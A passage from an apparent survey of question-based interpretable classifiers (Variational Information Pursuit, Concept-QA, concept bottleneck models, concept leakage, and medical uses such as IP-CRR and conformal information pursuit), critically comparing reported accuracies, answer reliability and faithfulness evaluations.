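Earlier systems filtered their concept lists with hand-made rules, such as deleting near-duplicates and concepts that resemble a class name. Chan and colleagues argue that V-IP doesn't need such filters because it never selects an uninformative query. This is true of duplicates, but it is true of class names only at the start of a chain. With 200 equally likely species, "Is it a blue jay?" provides 0.045 bits, but when only the blue jay and one other species remain, it provides a full bit, the most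 any yes-or-no question can provide. A chain could therefore end with a question about the label itself, so filtering is still necessary for the explanation, even if it may be unnecessary for accuracy.

### Concept-QA and yes-or-no answers

Three of the four researchers soon rejected CLIP scores as answers. In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) argue that a reader understands a chain of queries and answers only if they can tell which other images would have produced the same answers. For one ImageNet photograph, the first query was "ingredients label" and the standardised score was −1.35. No reader can tell which other photographs would get that score. After eleven queries, the last of which was about shrimp, the probability was concentrated on the bison, the bighorn and the Arabian camel.

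Their replacement, Concept-QA, is a network of about 70,000 parameters that takes CLIP's embeddings of an image and a concept and estimates the probability that the concept is present. A threshold turns this into "yes" or "no". To train it without human annotation, the researchers asked GPT whether each concept matters for recognising each class. If GPT said no, the training label was zero for every image of that class. Otherwise the label was CLIP's score, rescaled so that the best-matching concept for the image received 1 and the worst 0. As a formula, for an image $x$ of class $y$,

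$$\hat P(C=1\mid x,y)=P_{\mathrm{GPT}}(C=1\mid y)\;P_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(C=1\mid x).$$

For example, GPT can rule out "a garment" for all tigers, but CLIP is needed to determine whether a particular tiger is white. After training, Concept-QA answers questions from the image alone.

The table shows V-IP's accuracy with these answers, in percent. The last column shows the accuracy of the black box, a linear classifier on the same CLIP encoder's image embeddings.

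| Dataset | Queries available | Average chain | V-IP | Same model, all answers | Black box on CLIP features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 5.5 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 21.3 | 77.3 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| CUB | 208 | 24.7 | 67.0 | 70.8 | 80.0 |
| Places365 | 2,207 | 32.1 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 49.6 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 80.2 |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe V-IP as close to the image-only baselines on every dataset except the birds. In the table, this is true of CIFAR-10, where the gap is 0.6 points, but not of ImageNet, where it is 12.0 points, almost as wide as the 13.0 on the birds. Early stopping accounts for 5.6 of the 12.0 points, so asking more questions could recover nearly half of the loss. The rest comes from replacing the embedding with answers. The earlier system, which used GPT-3's queries and raw scores with the same CLIP encoder,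 trailed the black box by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on ImageNet and 16 on the birds.

Automating the questions also reduced accuracy on the bird images. The 2022 classifier, which used human-made attributes, was almost ten points more accurate with ten fewer questions.

One ImageNet chain, for a photograph of a great white shark, shows how V-IP can recover from a wrong answer. Concept-QA answered that the subject was not a mammal, was an animal and had scaly skin, but then wrongly answered that it did not live near water. V-IP asked several questions about snakes before it asked about a marine animal and got a "yes". After 13 queries three kinds of shark remained, and "stocky body" separated the great white from the tiger shark. A reader can find the mistake in this chain and see which questions followed from it.

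### How often the answers are right

The researchers checked the answers by labelling a sample of image-concept pairs from each dataset themselves. Concept-QA's answers matched their labels on 80 to 87 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset. CLIP scores with a cut-off at the average matched on only 51 to 58 percent. The better version of BLIP-2, a vision-language model with 4.1 billion parameters, matched on 70 to 87 percent.

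These percentages make every system that tends to answer "no" look better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most photographs. On CIFAR-100, a weaker version of BLIP-2 matched the researchers' answers on 86 percent of pairs while finding almost none of the concepts that were present. Concepts can therefore have been present in only about 15 percent of the pairs, so answering "no" to every question would have been right about 85 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for Concept-QA.

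The F1 score is more informative because it ignores correct "no" answers. If $TP$ counts the correct "yes" answers, $FP$ the false ones and $FN$ the concepts missed,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{FP+FN}{TP}=\frac{2(1-F_1)}{F_1}.$$

Concept-QA's F1 ranged from 0.38 on CIFAR-100 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10, which means it made 3.3 and 1.2 errors, respectively, for every correct "yes". On the birds, its F1 was 0.54, or 1.7 errors per correct "yes". It beat thresholded CLIP on all five datasets, but it made too many errors for a single "yes" in these chains to be taken as established.

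A year earlier, Chan and colleagues found that CLIP scores, with the best cut-off, matched 88.2 percent of the human attribute annotations on the birds, and concluded that noise did little harm to interpretability. But most of the 312 attributes are absent from any one bird, so this average, like the previous one, can be high even if CLIP misses many of the attributes that are present.

A larger model would answer some questions better, but in 2024 it was too slow. BLIP-2 took 1.52 seconds per question and image, compared with 0.04 seconds for Concept-QA. One pass through ImageNet during V-IP training would have taken 4,128 GPU hours with BLIP-2 instead of half an hour. These timings reflect the hardware and models of that time.

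### Learning the questions

GPT wrote its lists without feedback on which questions helped. In *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023) used training data to choose the queries. They collected about 300,000 candidate phrases from language models and computed CLIP's text embedding for each. Their query list, or dictionary, consists of fewer than 1,000 points in the same space, which gradient descent moves to reduce V-IP's classification error. Each point stands for the nearest candidate phrase, so every query still has a name.

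The network that picks the questions outputs a position in the list, so moving the points can change which question a position stands for. One position began as "driver", became "driver on the road" and ended as "van on the road", so the network would have had to relearn when to pick it. Kolek and colleagues therefore alternate between four updates of V-IP with the list frozen and one update of the list with V-IP frozen. On CIFAR-10 this reached 95.12 percent, against 87.00 percent when they updated everything at once. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

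Here the chain length is a fixed budget. The last two columns compare yes-or-no answers with the underlying CLIP scores, in percent accuracy.

| Dataset | Questions asked | Yes-or-no answers | Continuous scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10 | 10 | 98.73 | 99.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.12 | 96.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 75.20 | 82.45 |
| ImageNet-100 | 50 | 83.99 | 87.73 |
| CUB | 100 | 74.52 | 81.65 |
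| Stanford-Cars | 100 | 82.39 | 87.20 |

The learned lists beat lists written by GPT on all six datasets. Kolek and colleagues also trained a black box, a two-layer network on the same CLIP features. They plotted its accuracy as a line above V-IP's without listing the values, but we can estimate the gap roughly from the table. The continuous scores are computed from the CLIP features, so the black box, which uses them directly, should reach at least about the accuracy in the last column. That puts the gap at around 7 points or more on the birds and CIFAR-100.

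For each image, the researchers rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and they count anything above 0.5 as "yes". The answer to "is there an anemone?" therefore depends on which other questions are in the list. In their example, a photograph of a jellyfish got a "yes" for "spaghetti-like strands", "anemone" and "UFO". The strands are its tentacles and its bell resembles a flying saucer, but "anemone" is wrong. Some of the learned phrases are also hard to interpret, such as a query that started as "wide mouth" and ended as "freight maul".

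### Concept bottleneck models with the same ingredients

Others had already combined a language model with CLIP in concept bottleneck models (CBMs). The label-free CBM (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) filters concepts generated by GPT-3, trains a layer to reproduce CLIP's concept scores from an image network's features, and adds a linear classifier whose weights are mostly zero. LaBo (Yang and colleagues, 2023) selects a fixed number of concepts for each class and feeds CLIP's concept scores to a linear classifier.

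V-IP's results against them depend heavily on the image encoder. Chan and colleagues report a lead of 7.7 points over the label-free CBM on CIFAR-10 (94.11 against 86.40 percent), and deficits of 4.8 points on ImageNet and 10.8 on the birds. They took the CBM figures from the original paper, and they note that its image networks had in some cases been trained on the dataset in question, which helps with fine detail. Kolek and colleagues later matched the encoder to the one in published CBM results, a smaller version of CLIP:

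| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| V-IP, learned queries | 88.55 | 68.02 |
| Residual CBM (2024) | 88.03 | 67.91 |
| LaBo | 87.52 | 67.36 |
| Label-free CBM | 86.77 | 67.45 |
| Post-hoc CBM | 82.08 | 56.00 |

Despite its name, the "post-hoc" CBM is a by-design model built on top of a trained network. V-IP's lead over the label-free CBM on CIFAR-10 falls from 7.7 points to 1.8, so most of the original lead probably came from the encoder. V-IP also used continuous scores here, with budgets of 128 and 823 queries, which cover nearly the entire query list at the sizes used in earlier work. The table therefore compares classifiers on long lists of scores and leaves out the short chains of yes-or-no answers that make V-IP worth considering.

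V-IP's advantage in the number of queries seems better supported. On photographs of flowers, aircraft and human actions, it needed 2 to 5 percent as many queries as LaBo for comparable accuracy. Both used the same CLIP encoder and the same lists of 25,000 to 47,000 concepts.

All these accuracies come from work on CLIP encoders first published in 2023 and 2024. A current vision-language model might answer the same questions much better, which would raise accuracy but would not by itself show that each score reflects only the concept it is named after.

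### How a score can carry more than its concept

Leakage is the name for label information that reaches the classifier through a concept score but has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose an image embedding has only two numbers, $r$ for redness and $s$ for size. A concept score is then a weighted sum of the two. "Loud music" might happen to score $a=2r+s$, and "mahout", an elephant driver, $b=r-s$. Neither concept is any use for identifying birds, but

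$$r=\frac{a+b}{3},\qquad s=\frac{a-2b}{3}.$$

A linear classifier can therefore recover redness and size exactly from the scores for loud music and mahouts. Its explanation would list loud music and mahouts as the concepts behind its prediction.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved a general version. Let the embedding have $d$ numbers, and let $k$ concepts have entirely random directions in that space. For any linear classifier with weights $w$ on the embedding, the best linear classifier on the $k$ random scores has an expected squared error of at most

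$$E(k)\le\lambda_{\max}\Bigl(1-\frac{k}{d}\Bigr)\|w\|^2\quad\text{for } k<d,\qquad E(k)=0\quad\text{for } k\ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the embedding in any direction. The bound shrinks steadily as concepts are added, and at $k=d$ there are as many equations as unknowns, so the scores determine the embedding completely. High accuracy then reveals nothing about whether the concepts mean anything.

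Concept-QA takes 512-dimensional embeddings as input, and its lists for CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet contain 824, 2,207 and 4,523 concepts. The embeddings of real phrases don't point in random directions, so these lists may not span the embedding space. If they do, a CBM that used all their continuous scores could reproduce the black box on CLIP features exactly.

The wording of the explanation also wouldn't be unique. If the example with two numbers included the concept "red", with a score of exactly $r$, the classifier could measure redness with a weight of 1 on "red", or with a weight of one third on each of "loud music" and "mahout". The predictions would be the same, but the explanations would name completely different concepts. The user would read whichever version the training procedure happened to choose. Such a CBM meets the formal condition for a by-design model because it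 uses only the scores it reports, but its explanation is as open to doubt as a post-hoc one.

V-IP shows a similar problem when it receives continuous scores. On the shark photograph, the version with raw CLIP scores had narrowed the label to the great white and the tiger shark after eight queries. Its next two queries were about a mahout (an elephant rider) and a shaggy mane, and it then gave the great white a probability of more than 80 percent. Neither shark has a rider or a mane, so accurate yes-or-no answers would have been "no" for both species and would not have helped distinguish them.

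### Random words as a control

Before the theorem appeared, Yan, Wang and colleagues found the effect in practice in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023). They built each concept from one to five random English words, used CLIP to score images against these concepts, and trained a linear classifier on the scores to identify the 200 bird species. With 512 concepts, random words did as well as attributes from GPT-3. With 256, they lost little accuracy. With 64, their accuracy dropped sharply, much more than that of the GPT-3 attributes.

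Yan and colleagues explain this geometrically. The embeddings of unrelated random words are nearly at right angles to each other, so 512 of them preserve almost all the information in an embedding of 512 numbers. They tested this explanation with similar phrases, such as "red wings" and "yellow wings", whose embeddings point in similar directions and so preserve less. Long lists of these phrases did worse than random words, but short lists did better because wing colours are relevant to birds.

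The control shows that accuracy with a long list can't be used to distinguish meaningful attributes from meaningless ones, not that GPT-3's attributes are meaningless. A result on ImageNet with thousands of continuous scores is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the concepts. Short lists are a better test. Accuracy on the birds was 60.27 percent with 32 attributes that a search had selected from GPT-3's pool and 40.58 percent with 32 drawn evenly from the same pool, so the choice of concepts clearly matters at that length. However, a pool that GPT-3 had written for ImageNet's classes gave 60.41 percent on the birds. This may be entirely because ImageNet includes many birds.

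### What the remedies cost

Yes-or-no answers limit leakage because each can carry at most one bit, so small differences between scores disappear. Kolek and colleagues found that this restriction lowered performance by between 0.8 points on RIVAL-10 and 7.3 on CIFAR-100, averaging 4.2 over the six datasets. They still consider it essential because a continuous score encodes more than the presence of a concept. Part of the loss is presumably information about the concept itself, such as how yellow a belly is, so the measured drop is an upper estimate of leakage's contribution.

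Even with the restriction, an answering network that has recognised the class could encode it in its answers. Naming one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, and an average ImageNet chain has almost 50 answers, which is more than enough to carry that information.

Concept-QA is trained to answer "no" for every image of a class when GPT declares the concept irrelevant to that class, whatever the image shows. A tiger photographed beside a person in a coat, for example, counts as an image without a garment. The network isn't given class labels as input, but, as with the majority-vote attributes for birds, it can match its training labels better by identifying the class and answering accordingly. This may help explain why, on nearly all the datasets, V-IP needed fewer of Concept-QA's yes-or-no answers than of CLIP's richer scores to reach a given accuracy. Neither the Concept-QA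 paper nor the paper on learned queries reports the obvious check of running V-IP on random words with yes-or-no answers and the same budget.

Srivastava and colleagues tried to tie concepts to visible evidence. Their model, VLG-CBM, learns from an object detector that must draw a box around each concept, which removes concepts that can't be seen, such as "loud music". Training also includes crops of single boxes, so the network learns to recognise a part without the rest of the image. But the detector is given only the concepts listed for the image's own class, so a clearly yellow belly is labelled "absent" if "yellow belly" is missing from the species' list. The class label therefore still affects the concept labels, though the crops should weaken its influence.

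They also propose capping the number of effective concepts, defined as the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight per class. With the cap at five, VLG-CBM beat earlier CBMs by 4.27 to 51.09 points across five benchmarks. Averaged over several caps, its lead ranged from only 0.45 to 29.78 points. The competitors' results evidently depended more on using many concepts. Leakage would explain this, but so could weaker concept predictions. Because these comparisons use the same cap for every method, they don't measure how much the cap itself reduces performance.

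The selected attributes of Yan and colleagues give an idea of that price, although they limit the length of the entire list instead of the number per class:

| Attributes in the list | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31.67% |
| 16 | 48.55% |
| 32 | 60.27% |
| 200 | 63.88% |
| 312 | 65.17% |

Cutting the attributes from 312 to 32 lowers accuracy by 4.9 points, and cutting them to 16 lowers it by another 11.7. A limit of five concepts per class is much looser, because each of the 200 species can use a different five. It also explains less than it seems to, because the winning species has to outscore 199 others, each with its own five concepts. A reader who wants to know why the tiger shark lost also needs the tiger shark's five concepts.

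### No attribution maps among the baselines

None of the three V-IP studies compares its chains with a post-hoc explanation. Their baselines are CBMs, other sources of answers and black-box accuracy. Yan and colleagues likewise compare concept lists with each other and with image features, and the methods that VLG-CBM was designed to improve on are all CBMs. In conference slides on Concept-QA, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal state as background that post-hoc methods don't provide faithful explanations, citing the disputed randomisation tests of 2018.

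Black-box accuracy shows how much accuracy a user loses by choosing a question-based model, and the other CBMs show whether V-IP loses less. Neither comparison tests whether a chain describes its model better than an attribution map describes the linear classifier on CLIP features. Leakage makes the result of such a test hard to predict. Every answer in a chain implies that the model used a named concept, such as "stocky body", and many of the "yes" answers in the researchers' own sample were wrong. An attribution map can highlight the wrong pixels, but it doesn't imply that the network used a particular concept.

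CIFAR-10 would be the easiest dataset to start with. V-IP with Concept-QA and the linear classifier use the same encoder and are within 0.6 points of each other on it, so accuracy would hardly complicate the comparison. An experimenter could cover the region showing the concept that V-IP names, or the pixels that the linear classifier's post-hoc explanation scores highest, and record how often each model's prediction changes compared with covering a random region of the same size.

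## Question-based classifiers on medical reports and images

Doctors already describe patients through named findings, such as an enlarged heart or a bluish veil over a mole, so medicine looks like a natural field for question-based classifiers. Three papers from 2025 applied Information Pursuit to the text of X-ray reports, to skin and ultrasound images, and to simulated doctor-patient conversations.

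### From 590,000 facts to 520 questions

In *IP-CRR*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained V-IP to decide whether a radiologist's report on a chest X-ray mentions a particular finding. The reports come from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset. To obtain the queries, the researchers split more than 220,000 reports into 660,000 sentences. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 listed the facts stated in some of these sentences, and a smaller language model, trained on those examples, extracted facts from the rest. This produced 590,000 facts, many of them the same finding in different words.

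An encoder then turned each fact into a list of 128 numbers, placing similar facts close together. The researchers grouped the facts with k-means clustering, kept the fact nearest the centre of each group and removed near-duplicates. Each of the remaining 520 short facts, such as "moderate size hiatal hernia", became a query.

Flan-T5-large, a general-purpose language model, answers the queries. It receives the report and one fact, and returns "yes", "no" or "unknown". The bird and clothing classifiers didn't need "unknown", but it is needed here because reports leave things out. If a report never mentions the heart, for example, there is no way to tell from the text whether its size is normal, even though the heart is visible in the X-ray. As before, V-IP chooses each query based on the answers so far. It stops when it reaches 85 percent confidence or after 200 queries.

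### Close on lung opacity, far behind on aortic calcification

The researchers compared IP-CRR with a CBM that uses the same 520 queries and with three black boxes. One was Flan-T5 itself, asked directly about the finding without any training on the task. The other two were versions of CXR-BERT, a language model specialised in chest X-ray reports. The researchers trained only the last layer of one version and every layer of the other.

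The table gives average precision, then F1. Average precision measures how well a model ranks reports with a given finding above reports without it. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores the share of reports that have the finding.

| Finding | CXR-BERT, all layers | CXR-BERT, last layer | Flan-T5 | CBM | IP-CRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.984 / 0.987 | 0.900 / 0.829 | 0.527 / 0.663 | 0.947 / 0.884 | 0.972 / 0.918 |
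| Aortic calcification | 0.992 / 0.991 | 0.361 / 0.223 | 0.073 / 0.139 | 0.345 / 0.241 | 0.578 / 0.350 |
| Support devices | 0.970 / 0.978 | 0.969 / 0.912 | 0.445 / 0.321 | 0.934 / 0.853 | 0.959 / 0.889 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.964 / 0.982 | 0.864 / 0.789 | 0.380 / 0.543 | 0.791 / 0.738 | 0.892 / 0.811 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.962 / 0.953 | 0.945 / 0.887 | 0.616 / 0.754 | 0.874 / 0.801 | 0.925 / 0.860 |
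| Pneumonia | 0.641 / 0.541 | 0.449 / 0.449 | 0.190 / 0.299 | 0.432 / 0.431 | 0.468 / 0.451 |

IP-CRR beat the CBM on every finding in both average precision and F1. Its average precision was almost as high as the fully trained CXR-BERT's on lung opacity and support devices, but 0.414 lower on aortic calcification. Even the two close results look weaker by F1. On lung opacity, IP-CRR made about 18 errors for every 100 correct detections, while CXR-BERT made about 3.

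These IP-CRR scores also come from asking all 520 questions. Its average precision on lung opacity was about 0.95 with 30 questions, roughly what the CBM achieved with all 520, and 0.97 with 100. For most findings, the classifier needed up to 150 questions to reach 95 percent confidence. An explanation with 150 questions would take far longer to read than the report in the paper's opening example, which has seven sentences.

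### Missing questions and wrong answers

In their reply to the paper's reviewers, Ge and colleagues gave two reasons for the weak results. IP-CRR has far fewer trainable parameters than CXR-BERT, and its query set covers some findings poorly. Of the 520 queries, 53 mention "opacity" but only 5 mention "aorta". Network size can't be the main reason, because a network of the same size did well on lung opacity. The shortage of queries is a more convincing explanation. Clustering keeps one fact per group, so findings that radiologists describe in many ways get more queries than rare ones. Some of the five aorta queries may also concern the shape of the aorta rather than calcium.

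However, adding the missing question might not be enough. Flan-T5, the model that answers IP-CRR's queries, had an F1 of 0.139 when the researchers asked it directly about aortic calcification, or about twelve errors for every correct detection. A differently worded prompt might work better, but this result suggests that wrong answers also contribute to the gap. The published paper lists the reliance on a general-domain language model as a limitation. Checking a sample of the answers about the aorta by hand would show which problem is larger.

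The dataset's labeling helps explain why the black box did so well. According to the same reply, a disease counts as absent unless the report states that it is present. The classifiers therefore predict what the radiologist wrote, which may differ from what the patient had. A model trained on the full text only has to learn a few phrases, such as "aortic knob calcifications".

This rule also led to a dispute over one of the paper's own chains. In the version under review, the example report described the heart size as stable. IP-CRR recorded "yes" for a normally shaped heart and predicted with 99 percent confidence that the heart was not enlarged. A reviewer objected that a heart can be both stable and enlarged, and that nobody can tell without the earlier report. Ge and colleagues replied that the prediction was correct under the labelling rule. That justifies the label, but the "yes" answer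 still went beyond what was in the report. In the published version, the example sentence reads "Heart size is normal".

### The comparison that the paper leaves out

Ge and colleagues justify a by-design model by arguing that post-hoc explanations lack faithfulness, but their results table compares only classifiers. They did not apply any attribution method to CXR-BERT, so the experiment provides no evidence about which explanations are more faithful.

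Aortic calcification would have been a good test case, because the correct evidence is usually a phrase that anyone can find in the report. An experimenter could check how often an attribution method applied to the fully trained CXR-BERT scores that phrase highest, and how often IP-CRR's chain contains a correct answer about it. If the attribution method usually found the phrase, a hospital would have little reason to accept the much less accurate classifier. If it often highlighted something else, the result would support the researchers' criticism of post-hoc methods on their own task.

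Speed matters less here because both models are fast enough for a single report. IP-CRR takes about one second for 30 questions, while CXR-BERT takes 8 milliseconds.

### Skipping doubtful answers in medical images

Wrong answers are also a problem for medical images, where a network has to determine whether a clinical sign is present. Ordinary V-IP learns which questions are informative on average, but it doesn't account for a normally reliable sign being hidden or blurred in a particular photograph. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis* (Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues, 2025) changes V-IP to skip questions whose answers are doubtful for a given image.

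They tried two measures of doubt. The first is the entropy of the answer. V-IP skips a question if the entropy is at least 0.95 bits, which happens when the network gives "yes" a probability between about 37 and 63 percent. The second measure uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off. If $\Phi$ is the probability of "yes" in one run and $\bar\Phi$ its average over all runs, the measure is

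$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\Phi(1-\Phi)\bigr]+\mathrm{Var}(\Phi)=\bar\Phi\,(1-\bar\Phi).$$

The first term on the left represents ambiguity in the image, and the second represents disagreement between runs. Their sum depends only on the average probability, as the right side shows. Two runs that give 10 and 90 percent produce the same total, 0.25, as two runs that both give 50 percent. The measure therefore ranks answers exactly as the entropy of the averaged probability would. It still detected wrong answers better than the entropy from a single run on all four datasets, so the benefit probably comes from averaging.

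The datasets are small. PH2 has 200 magnified photographs of moles with 8 annotated signs, and Derm7pt has 827 such photographs with 38 signs. BrEaST has 256 breast ultrasound images with 7 signs. The researchers used 3,230 photographs of skin conditions and 22 signs from SkinCon. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten random splits of the data, with the average number of questions in brackets. The last column shows an idealised version that skips exactly the questions the network would have answered wrongly.

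| Dataset | CBM | V-IP | Skipping doubtful answers | Skipping all wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 92.0 (8) | 88.0 (8.0) | 92.1 (6.3) | 92.5 (6.1) |
| Derm7pt | 82.0 (38) | 81.8 (26.8) | 83.5 (23.7) | 92.3 (18.4) |
| BrEaST | 85.9 (7) | 87.6 (6.3) | 88.1 (6.6) | 89.4 (6.2) |
| SkinCon | 75.0 (22) | 74.8 (17.9) | 75.8 (14.9) | 76.6 (14.5) |

Skipping doubtful answers raised accuracy on all four datasets, but by less than two points on three of them, and accuracy on the smaller datasets varied by several points between splits. On Derm7pt, accuracy rose but F1 fell from 81.4 to 77.1. According to the abstract, explanations became 20 percent shorter, but the reduction in the table averages 11 percent and reaches 20 percent only on PH2. The chains for BrEaST became slightly longer. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues conclude that better estimates of doubt would add little, but on Derm7pt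 the idealised version was almost nine points more accurate.

The paper's April 2026 revision adds a second model, which considers how doubtful each question is when choosing the next one, rather than excluding doubtful questions. It also penalises doubtful choices during training and uses a new stopping rule. On Derm7pt, it reached 90.4 percent accuracy with 23.5 questions. On OAI, a set of knee X-rays, it reached 60.2 percent with 7.2 of the 10 available questions, compared with 51.3 percent for the model that excludes doubtful questions. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely than V-IP's did, with an average gap on Derm7pt of 3.7 percentage points against 6.2 for V-IP.

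### How skipped questions can carry evidence

The large gain on Derm7pt raises a problem for the explanation. V-IP was 81.2 percent accurate with all 38 answers. The new model was nine percentage points more accurate with fewer answers, even though the network that supplied them was no more accurate. A subset of the answers can't contain more information than the full set, so either the new classifier uses the answers much better, or the uncertainty estimates supply extra information about the image.

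Using such information is legitimate, because a doctor also gives less weight to a sign that is hard to see. But the network computes its doubt about every question, including those that never appear in the chain, from the whole image. Suppose a bluish veil is harder to judge in malignant moles than in harmless ones. Skipping that question would then be evidence of malignancy, and the classifier could learn to use it, although the chain would show only the questions V-IP asked.

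Ordinary Information Pursuit avoids this problem because each choice depends only on earlier answers. The new versions would also need to report uncertainty about the skipped questions, which would make the explanation longer. Training a separate classifier on the answers without the pattern of skipped questions would show how much that pattern contributes.

For one ultrasound image of a malignant tumour, ordinary V-IP selected two highly doubtful questions, received wrong answers to both and classified the tumour as benign. The version that excludes doubtful questions skipped them and gave "malignant" a probability of more than 90 percent after five steps. As in *IP-CRR*, the introduction criticises saliency maps as potentially misleading, but the experiments don't include any.

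### Choosing questions with a language model's uncertainty

The two systems above learned their label probabilities from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples. A language model could estimate them from its general knowledge, but its probabilities are often too high or too low. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) replaces entropy with a measure of uncertainty that corrects for these errors.

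C-IP relies on conformal prediction. The researchers take cases with known labels and record the probability the model gives each correct label. They then set a threshold $\tau$ that, say, 90 percent of these probabilities exceed. For a new case, every label with a probability above $\tau$ goes into a prediction set $\mathcal C$, which should contain the correct label about 90 percent of the time. If the model is confidently wrong on many of the known cases, the threshold drops and the sets grow.

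A large set means that many labels remain plausible. C-IP therefore asks the question that is expected to leave the smallest set. If a question about fever would leave three diagnoses on average and a blood test would leave 1.5, it chooses the blood test. The connection to Information Pursuit is an upper bound on the entropy:

$$H(Y\mid X)\le \lambda_\alpha+(1-\alpha_N)\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[|\mathcal C(X)|\bigr].$$

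Here $1-\alpha$ is the intended coverage. The constants $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\alpha_N$ depend on it and on the number of known cases, and $\lambda_\alpha$ also depends on the number of labels. The bound is loose. With 20 labels, 100 known cases and 90 percent coverage, it is about 1.04 bits even when every set contains a single label. The looseness doesn't affect the choice of question, since the constants are the same for all candidates. A more serious limitation is that the coverage holds on average over many random histories of a given length, and may fail for the particular history that C-IP produces.

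### Twenty Questions and simulated patients

Chan and colleagues first tested C-IP on Twenty Questions, in which one language model asks another questions to identify which of 20 animals is the answer. Both models were Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024. The table gives the share of games won, with the average number of questions in brackets.

| Questions | Answers | IP | C-IP |
|---|---|---|---|
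| Fixed list of 85 | Yes or no | 29% (10.7) | 29% (11.3) |
| Fixed list of 85 | Free text | 71% (13.8) | 83% (8.9) |
| Written by the model | Yes or no | 31% (11.4) | 37% (11.9) |
| Written by the model | Free text | 65% (10.0) | 83% (10.6) |

C-IP and IP won equally often with a fixed list and yes-or-no answers, contrary to the claim in the paper's appendix that C-IP outperformed IP in all four settings. Uncertainty of Thought, a method that plans several questions ahead, won 57 percent of games with yes-or-no answers, which again shows a weakness of greedy selection. With two other small models, C-IP did no better on open questions than asking the model for its next question.

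Free-text answers helped far more than the new measure of uncertainty. This may be partly because the answering model has access to the animal's identity and can reveal more than was requested. Such answers are harder to interpret than a plain "yes" for a user who wants to know which facts led to a prediction.

The medical test used MediQ, a dataset built from US medical licensing examinations. One copy of Llama played a doctor choosing among four answers to an exam question, and another played the patient. There were 290 cases in internal medicine, 217 in paediatrics and 108 in neurology. C-IP was more accurate than IP at every step in internal medicine and paediatrics, and about as accurate in neurology, where only 36 cases were available to set the threshold. The paper plots these results as curves without listing the values.

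The simulation is easier than a real consultation because the simulated doctor chose only from questions that the case file could answer. Using the same list of questions for every case often led to unknown answers, so the researchers turned the facts of each case into its questions. The experiment therefore tests the order in which a model should receive known facts, but not whether it can think of the right question.

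At the end, C-IP also has the model write a paragraph that summarises the chain and explains its decision. The chain records the information the model got from the patient, but the paragraph is a post-hoc explanation and may describe reasoning that the model did not use to reach its answer.

### What clinicians have compared

None of these three papers tested its chains on clinicians. The closest clinical studies compare heat maps with written text or diagrams, some measuring doctors' decisions and others their opinions.

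*Fool Me Once?* (2024) has the most suitable design. In this preregistered study, 85 clinical participants saw medical images, each with one finding suggested by an AI system. Every participant worked under four conditions, in random order: no explanation, a saliency map, a written explanation, or both. The study defines a useful explanation as one that helps a person tell whether the prediction is correct. Replacing the written explanation with a question chain would give the missing comparison. The skin and ultrasound classifiers would suit this design better than IP-CRR, because a saliency map needs an image and IP-CRR works on a report that a radiologist has already written.

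*Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023), a smaller, qualitative study of heart sounds, comes closer to the idea behind question chains. It randomly assigned participants to see either a diagram of the heart murmur, drawn in terms that clinicians use, or one of two kinds of saliency map. Participants gave their own diagnosis before they saw the system's, so the study can show whether the explanation changed their minds, which asking about preferences can't.

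Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, asked 33 physicians to rate several kinds of explanation. They preferred a box drawn around the relevant area together with a written report, and rated this combination best for understandability, completeness, speed and applicability. But half of the participants trusted the AI system's false diagnoses across the explanations tested. A trial of question chains would therefore have to include wrong predictions, and wrong answers within the chains, to test whether doctors notice them.

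## Text classifiers that select their evidence, compared with word attribution

Chattopadhyay and colleagues left their news headlines out of the comparison with attribution methods, but other researchers have examined both kinds of explanation on text, mainly with select-then-predict models. These models extract some words or a passage, then classify the text from that extract alone. Keeping only the words that an attribution method scores highest also produces an extract. Even if the two extracts look alike, only the select-then-predict extract is guaranteed to contain everything the classifier used.

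### Scoring an extract by deleting words

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed two scores for such extracts in 2020, as part of a benchmark called ERASER. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted label for the text $x$. Let $R$ be the selected words, $x_R$ the text reduced to those words, and $x_{\setminus R}$ the text without them. Then

$$\mathrm{sufficiency}(R)=s(x)-s(x_R),\qquad \mathrm{comprehensiveness}(R)=s(x)-s(x_{\setminus R}).$$

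Suppose a classifier rates a film review 0.95 positive. Its rating is 0.90 when it receives only the words "superbly acted" and 0.40 when it receives the review without them. Those words score 0.05 on sufficiency (lower is better) and 0.55 on comprehensiveness (higher is better).

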